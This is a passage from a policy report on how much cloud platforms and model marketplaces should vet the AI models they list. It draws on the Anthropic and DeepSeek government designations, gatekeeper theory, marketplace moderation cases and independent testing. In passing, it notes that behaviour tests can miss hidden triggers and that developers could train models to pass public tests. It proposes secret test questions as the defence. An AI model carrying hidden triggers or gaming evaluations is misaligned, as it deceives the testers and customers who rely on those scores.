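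Hegseth had at first threatened a much broader ban, announcing in February that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between those contracts and selling Claude to anyone. The ban would have closed the sales channel that brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue.

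The formal designation was narrower, and the cloud providers interpreted it that way. In early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay available, including through Foundry, to every customer except the Pentagon. Google said that Claude would remain in its cloud and that Google could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. Amazon told customers they could keep using Claude for work that didn't involve the Pentagon, and offered to help them move their Pentagon work to other models.

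Commercial customers therefore kept their access, and Anthropic's sales through cloud platforms kept growing. A contractor with both military and civilian work could block Claude in the cloud accounts it used for Pentagon projects, but it also had to find out which of its suppliers' apps used Claude.

The courts have split because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic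 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

#### DeepSeek

The government also based its order against DeepSeek on the law that survived in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. It warned that the technology could track users and send sensitive data to China (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). China's foreign and commerce ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

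The same law excluded one developer over what it might do with users' data and another over limits it had placed on its customer. A private company that copied the government's list would adopt both judgments, though the second has little to do with whether Claude is safe to use for reading invoices.

The DeepSeek order was also a poor warning to others, because hardly anyone knew about it. DHS dated it July 24, the same day as the industry letter in defense of open models, but didn't publish it until October 20. The order doesn't require Microsoft or Amazon to remove DeepSeek's models from their public catalogs, and commercial customers can still use them.

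Civilian agencies may find the order hard to carry out. It covers their approved-product lists and extends to outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems. An agency can easily delete DeepSeek's own app, but to find a Teams app whose maker uses a DeepSeek model, it would have to ask every supplier, because Microsoft doesn't require developers to name their models.

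## How much vetting to ask of platforms

If the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude or DeepSeek, it would be acting as a customer choosing its own suppliers. A standing duty on Microsoft, Amazon or Slack to vet everything they list would affect every developer and customer, so it needs a stronger justification. The usual case for such a duty assumes that platforms can detect harmful models, can stop them, will use that power fairly, and can do the job more cheaply than anyone else.

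### Gatekeeper theory

The argument is older than AI. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined laws that penalize one party for failing to prevent another's wrongdoing. A company that wants to sell shares on the strength of false accounts, for example, needs an auditor to sign them. If the auditor is liable for signing, it has a reason to refuse, and the fraud fails. Kraakman thought this kind of liability works only under certain conditions:

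- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Model catalogs meet the first two conditions fairly well. A regulator can't easily penalize a developer with no assets in its country, and a cloud provider owes customers little when another company's model fails. The third condition is harder to meet because a company can often get a model elsewhere online, whereas it can't replace an auditor's signature that way.

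The theory also assumes a wrongdoer, such as someone who uploads a malicious model under an abandoned name on Hugging Face. It fits the meeting-notes app less well, because nobody intended the app to invent decisions, and its maker would probably be glad to hear about the fault.

Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who only decide whom to let in, from "chaperones", who keep watching afterward. Slack acts mostly as a bouncer when it reviews listings. A cloud provider that runs a model can also act as a chaperone, because every request passes through its machines.

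Lennart Heim and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify customers' identities and enforce rules. They were mainly concerned with the development of the most powerful models, which takes so many chips that a provider can recognize it without reading the customer's data. The use of a finished model is much harder to spot. A company can run gpt-oss-120b on one chip, and the provider can't tell from the number of chips rented whether the model is reading newsletters or paying invoices.

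### A model is both content and a tool

Gorwa and Veale (2024) make the most developed argument that detection is harder for models than for posts or videos. Their paper, *Moderating model marketplaces*, studies sites that let outsiders upload models and are used mostly by programmers and hobbyists. Microsoft and Google get many of the models in their catalogs from Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, so their catalogs have some of the same problems.

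A model contains content because it can memorize parts of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt can retrieve a copyrighted text from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the text.

A model can also reconstruct information that nobody gave it in that form. It might imitate a person's voice, or combine facts from several websites into a biography that reveals something private. A platform often can't see the training data, and even if it could, the problem might appear only in the model's output.

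But a model is also an open-ended tool that can serve both security researchers and criminals. Gorwa and Veale describe three standards that a platform could use to judge a model. The judgment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that attempted every browser attack the US government set it, would depend heavily on which standard the platform used.

| Standard | Closest legal idea | What the platform has to find out | GLM-5.2 |
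|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Intent | What the developer made the model for | Would pass, as a general-purpose model |
| Known misuse | Knowledge | What people have done with it, often on other companies' machines | Depends on who reports misuse |
| Possible use | Strict liability | Everything harmful it could do | Would fail, along with most capable coding models |

Intended use is the easiest standard to apply because the platform can read the model card, but a dishonest developer can lie in the card. The other standards require the platform to monitor or predict events in the outside world.

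An AI model is both content that a platform hosts and a tool for producing more content, which makes it harder to moderate than either would be alone. Removing a video deals with that copy, but after a platform removes a model, people who downloaded it can keep using it to produce new content, and can connect it to software that does so automatically. Leaving the model up can be just as hard to defend, because the platform has no single harmful item to check against its rules.

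A platform can check a good deal about a model without judging how people will use it. It can find out whether the files came from the named developer, whether they contain malicious code and whether customers are getting the declared version. The argument that platforms can detect problems is strong for these checks. It is weaker for the model's behavior, since tests can miss rare failures and hidden triggers, and weakest for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

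### How three sites moderated models

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first well-known case, in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, had trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post there more than 30,000 times and then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to try. The company eventually blocked all access. Its staff couldn't find a license or access restriction that would limit the model to research.

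Hugging Face later wrote a detailed policy, which included enforcing the licenses developers attach to their work. In 2023 it removed a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. It said it did so because the license for the underlying software prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials were behind the request to remove the model. They thought a platform shouldn't volunteer to enforce arbitrary licenses, and should at most recognize an approved list of licenses whose terms it could realistically apply.

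GitHub, a site for sharing software, has dealt with dual-use tools for longer. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email product. Attackers were already using the flaws, but security researchers routinely publish such code after a fix is available. Some critics suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, which owns it. After a public consultation, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

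In 2019, GitHub also removed copies of DeepNude, an app that created fake nude images of women. Gorwa and Veale still found several copycat versions there in late 2023. The policy evidently covered these versions, but GitHub hadn't fully enforced it.

Civitai, a marketplace for image-generating models, started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When an artist objected to a model that copied his style, the company emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation. Civitai adopted stricter rules in 2023, including human review of images made with models of real people or minors. But the review depended on the uploader labeling the model correctly, and someone making illegal images was unlikely to do that. Slack's rules have the same weakness where they rely on an app maker to declare a change of model.

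From these cases, Gorwa and Veale identified four practices, each with an obvious limit.

| Practice | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making access harder | Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in, share contact details and accept a license | The site didn't verify the details, and users could pass on their copies |
| Custom licenses | The OpenRAIL licenses prohibit uses such as trying to predict criminality | The platform has to interpret vague terms and can't see most uses |
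| Added safeguards | Civitai scanned images with Amazon's image-recognition software | Users could run the model elsewhere without the scan |
| Open policymaking | GitHub changed its malware rule after public comment | A large platform can't debate every decision in public |

They concluded that platforms need outside help to analyze models, and proposed "evidence packs", standard forms that set out what a complaint must contain. A pack might include the model's exact version, the prompts and settings, the number of attempts and the output. An employer whose meeting notes contained an invented decision could attach the transcript and the notes, but would have trouble giving the model's version because the app maker may never have disclosed it.

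#### What has changed since

The sites have become stricter about sexual images of real people. In 2024 GitHub banned projects designed to create such images without consent. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. One of those laws, the US Take It Down Act, now requires sites that host users' content to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover the models that generate the images.

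Civitai's ban moved many of the models elsewhere instead of eliminating them. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had been on Civitai. Some Civitai users had expected removals since 2023 and downloaded their favorites in advance.

Gorwa and Veale also complained that neither the EU AI Act nor the Digital Services Act was written with model marketplaces in mind, and that is still largely true.

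### Whether removal stops a model

The transfer from Civitai to Hugging Face casts serious doubt on the premise that platforms can stop harmful models. In Kraakman's terms, the users had a market alternative. A business also has several, including another cloud, the developer's own API and a downloaded copy.

Supporters of gatekeeping can reply that removal can be useful even if it is incomplete. Many customers pick a model from a list and would pick another if that model disappeared. Removal is also more effective against a model such as Kimi K3, which is too large for most companies to run themselves.

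So removing a model protects careless customers better than it stops determined ones. Removal still helps with accidental failures, which make up most of an ordinary employer's risk, because an employer doesn't want a faulty model and will usually cooperate once it knows about the fault. For these failures, promptly telling customers about the fault may do more good than delisting the model without notifying them.

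### Whether platforms would use the power fairly

Kraakman's conditions don't include fairness to the companies that a gatekeeper shuts out. Auditors don't usually compete with the companies they audit, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell their own models alongside other developers' models. EU competition law uses "gatekeeper" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a company with so much control over access to customers that the law restricts how it may use that control.

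#### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Meta's handling of WhatsApp is the clearest recent example of a platform excluding competing AI products. In mid-October 2025, Meta introduced a policy that prohibited other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from using the WhatsApp Business API, which businesses use to exchange messages with customers. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about orders, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. That left Meta AI as the only general assistant on WhatsApp, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

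Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December and extended it to Italy in April 2026. That ended the Italian authority's jurisdiction, and it closed its case in June, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

Meta had let the rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in March, but for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (The Straits Times (2026), *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*). The order applies until the investigation ends or June 2029.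 If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue.

Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

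The Commission's findings are provisional, and its investigation has no deadline. Meta also didn't exclude the chatbots for failing a safety review, so the case isn't evidence that platforms abuse such reviews. But almost eight months passed between Meta's new policy and the Commission's order, which shows how long a regulator can take to deal with a technical excuse. A regulator would probably need even longer to test a vague claim that a rival's model was unsafe, especially if the platform had never published a safety standard.

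#### The clouds' stakes in developers

Cloud providers' interests are more complicated than Meta's, because they invest in some of their competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, note that Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, about 88% of the spending went to Google or to developers that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had invested in.

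A cloud company could favor these developers without refusing anyone a listing, by testing their models first or writing gentler warnings about them. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for its best chips to serve a major AI developer that was its partner. The same conflict of interest would arise in decisions about listings.

Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5 despite Amazon's stake in Anthropic, so an investment doesn't always produce favoritism. But an outsider can't tell which of a cloud provider's interests will prevail in a given case.

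#### The proposal for neutrality rules

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law against unfair discrimination, modeled on rules for telephone and internet companies. Their main example is Windsurf, an AI coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic cited limited capacity, but its cofounder Jared Kaplan also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

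Under the proposed law, a model provider couldn't unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, access, speed or reliability. It also couldn't give priority for scarce computing power to companies it had invested in, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app's confidential business information to compete with that app. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

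These rules are aimed at developers that sell access to their models, not at marketplaces that decide which models to list. Windsurf would benefit as a customer of Anthropic. A small developer that Amazon had refused to list would have a much weaker claim, because it would be seeking to supply Amazon, not buy from it. The draft defines a provider as anyone who "offers" a foundation model, which might include a cloud that sells other developers' models. It also bans "undue" preferences for any person. A rejected developer could try to build a case on those words, but they weren't written for that purpose.

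The proposal is meant to let providers make security decisions, such as refusing companies controlled by foreign adversaries or acting against fraud and security incidents. But the sample text on fraud and security incidents is garbled. Read literally, it means that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity, when it was presumably meant to establish that nothing prevents a provider from doing so. A cloud provider that dropped a model for a poor safety score would need clearer wording.

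In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeat the case for neutrality and say Congress or the states could act. They note that the European Commission has decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on gatekeepers, to generative AI services. They also warned in May that Cursor and xAI would have reasons to favor each other if SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX has since bought it.

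The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, thinks it is too early for such rules. Its *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that AI markets are still open to newcomers and that early regulation could discourage innovation. Unlike users of a social network, users of a model gain little from other people using it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have succeeded if the big technology companies could easily have carried their dominance into AI.

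Some of Ramzanali and Rajan's own figures support ICLE's position. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, so the market doesn't look locked. But OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with money and computing power from the companies they were challenging. Even in a competitive market, one biased listing decision can hurt a small developer, because the developer may not survive long enough to win customers elsewhere.

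Without legal requirements, the premise that platforms will be fair is therefore the weakest of the four. It becomes more plausible if platforms must apply published tests to all models, including their own and their partners', and give reasons that outsiders can check.

### Whether platforms can do it most cheaply

A cloud provider can scan a file once for thousands of customers, so it's clearly the most efficient place to do that check. The same is true of verifying a developer's identity and confirming that an endpoint serves the declared model.

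Other failures depend on what the customer does with the model. The maker of the invoice agent can test it on real invoices, but a cloud provider would have to anticipate every possible use.

Platforms also differ in their resources. Gorwa and Veale reported that Civitai had fewer than ten employees, and doubted that even Hugging Face could analyze all its models for every harm. Microsoft has far more resources, but a duty designed for Microsoft could drive out smaller competing marketplaces. The premise about cost supports having platforms run the checks that are the same for every customer, and leaving the rest to the companies that build and use the apps.

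### Four ways to write the duty

A government, or a large customer negotiating with a platform, could choose among four designs.

- **Disclosure only.** The platform publishes each model's exact version, developer, operator and base model, along with a list of the checks it has made. Makers of listed apps have to name their models and report changes.
- **A published minimum of checks.** The platform also verifies each hosted model's source, scans its files, runs a standard set of behavior tests and checks regularly that customers are getting the declared model.
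- **Full safety approval.** The platform lists a model only after deciding that it's safe for business use, and reviews each new version.
- **A duty to carry.** The platform must list every lawful model on reasonable terms.

The table uses the invented company from the discussion of internal apps. Half of the company's AI requests go to catalog models, 10% go to listed apps, and the other 40% don't pass through a public listing.

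| | Disclosure only | Published minimum | Full safety approval | Duty to carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it could detect | Nothing directly, but others could test more easily | False origins, malicious files, common failures and some substitutions | The same, plus some rarer failures | Nothing |
| Share of requests covered | 60% | 60%, with tests of the model itself for 50% | 60% at first, probably less later | 60%, possibly more later |
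| Cost to small developers | Very low | Low, if the platform pays for automated checks | High | Low, if the law also limits fees |
| Room for conflicts of interest | Search rankings | Choice of tests | Almost every decision | Fees, rankings and quality of service |
| Appeal needed | Correction of a false entry | Retest on the failed check | Full review by an outsider | Ruling on whether a model is lawful |

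#### Disclosure only

Disclosure would fix several problems that make current listings hard to use. An employer could tell Microsoft's two gpt-oss-120b services apart, and the maker of a Slack app could no longer give "OpenAI" as the name of its model. Developers would pay little to comply and would have few decisions to appeal.

But someone still has to read the disclosed information and act on it. A small company that learned exactly which version of a model its meeting-notes app used might not know whether that version was any good. A dishonest app maker could also switch to a cheaper model and keep declaring the old one, and disclosure alone wouldn't reveal the switch.

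#### A published minimum of checks

A published minimum standard for vetting would catch more problems, and platforms can already do most of the work it would require. Under that standard, a cloud should refuse a model if it can't verify the source or if it finds malicious code. A poor behavior score is a matter of degree, so the cloud could publish the score and require safeguards, as Microsoft did with Grok 4.3, without having to declare the model safe or unsafe.

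That approach also answers part of Gorwa and Veale's objection. A security company might have a good reason to use a model that writes attack code, and a published score would let it choose the model knowingly. An employer buying a customer-service model could use the same score to reject the model.

For listed apps, the minimum would be lower, because Slack can't test the model separately from the app. It could ask for the model's exact name, notice of changes and the results of a test on the finished app. Slack could then repeat some of that test from an account the developer doesn't know about.

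Platforms may treat a minimum vetting requirement as the most they need to do, and customers could read "passed" as "safe". Platforms should therefore show the scores and the number of tests instead of awarding a badge.

#### Full safety approval

Approval offers the least trustworthy assurance, although it sounds the most protective, because no platform can honestly certify that a general-purpose model is safe for every business use. A customer who believed the certificate might drop precautions that would have worked.

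It would also be slow. Microsoft took 82 days to list Grok 4. If every approval took that long, a developer that released a new version every three months would have about nine days to sell each one before replacing it. Large developers could sell through their own APIs in the meantime. A small developer that relied on the catalog for customers might have to stop improving its model to keep it approved.

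Conflicts of interest would be worst here, because a platform that judged a rival's model "unsafe" without explaining why could end the rival's business on that platform. An appeal would have to go to someone who has access to the test results and no financial interest in the outcome.

Approval makes more sense for a finished product with one job. A tester could send the invoice agent several hundred forged letters and count how often it changed the bank details. The result would apply to that agent with those permissions, which is what the manufacturer needs to know.

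#### A duty to carry every lawful model

A duty to carry would deal with favoritism most directly. It might also keep some customers from leaving the catalog to download a rejected model and run it without any checks. The platform could still add a warning.

The WhatsApp case shows why such a duty would need a rule on price. Meta let its rivals return, but charged a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to keeping them out. Running models is also expensive. Keeping even one chip ready for each of the 11,000 models on Microsoft's product page would take 11,000 chips, many of them idle. The law could instead require cloud providers to list every model but leave customers to rent the machines to run them.

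Deciding what counts as lawful is harder. Regulators and platforms can disagree, as they apparently did over the DeepSeek app in Germany. A cloud provider required to carry lawful models might have to keep a suspicious one listed until a court ruled. It would at least need the power to suspend a model immediately for malicious code or a false identity, with a quick review afterward.

The published minimum is the best general choice of the four. It catches most of what platforms are good at detecting and leaves them less discretion than approval does. A narrow fairness rule would strengthen it by requiring a platform to apply the same tests, at the same speed, to its own models and those of companies it has invested in as it applies to other models. This would extend the useful part of the neutrality proposal to marketplaces without forcing cloud providers to host every model.

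### Making appeals work

An appeal is worth little if the developer doesn't know what it is appealing against. The platform should give the developer the model version it tested, the settings, the failed answers and the rule it applied. Evidence packs would also help, because the developer could see exactly what a complainant had alleged.

Whether a listing stays up during an appeal should depend on how dangerous the problem is. A model with malicious files should stay down until the review is over, but one with a disputed benchmark score can stay up with a note about the dispute. The platform should tell customers who already use the model about either decision, since their deadlines may be shorter than the platform's.

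Small developers may also need help to appeal. In 2020 the US recording industry got GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos. GitHub restored it after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands. Gorwa and Veale counted more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub offered to connect developers with legal help. They couldn't tell how many developers accepted. A developer who wanted to stay anonymous might decline, because a formal reply under US copyright law has to identify the person making it.

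### One test that every platform accepts

Independent testing could reduce both the conflicts of interest and the cost. Suppose that a thorough assessment costs €60,000 and a small developer releases four versions a year. The developer would pay €720,000 a year if three clouds each required their own assessment, but €240,000 if all three accepted the same one. If it earned €1 million a year from catalogs, those costs would be 72% and 24% of that revenue. Even the lower figure is a heavy burden, so it would make sense to reserve the full assessment for major versions and use cheaper automated tests for small changes.

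The US government already lets agencies share security assessments of cloud services through a program called FedRAMP. One agency can reuse an assessment made for another, but each still decides whether to use the service. Cloud providers could likewise share assessments of AI models and decide separately which to offer. If they instead agreed to refuse every model that failed, they might break competition law, and a single mistaken result would shut a developer out of all of them.

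A tester's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported that emissions were just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

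The conflict of interest is the same for language models, although their behavior is harder to measure than smoke. Cloud platforms could pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales of models, and the fund could assign a tester to each developer. A second tester would repeat a sample of the tests.

Developers could also train their models to pass a shared test if its questions were public, so the testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. That complicates appeals, because a developer can't challenge a question it isn't allowed to see. An independent reviewer could examine the secret questions on the developer's behalf.

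Companies could also use published results outside the marketplaces. If the tester identified an open-weight model by the hashes of its files, a company running the model on its own machines could check that its copy matched. The behavior scores would be only a starting point, but they would give the company some evidence about a model that no platform had reviewed for it.
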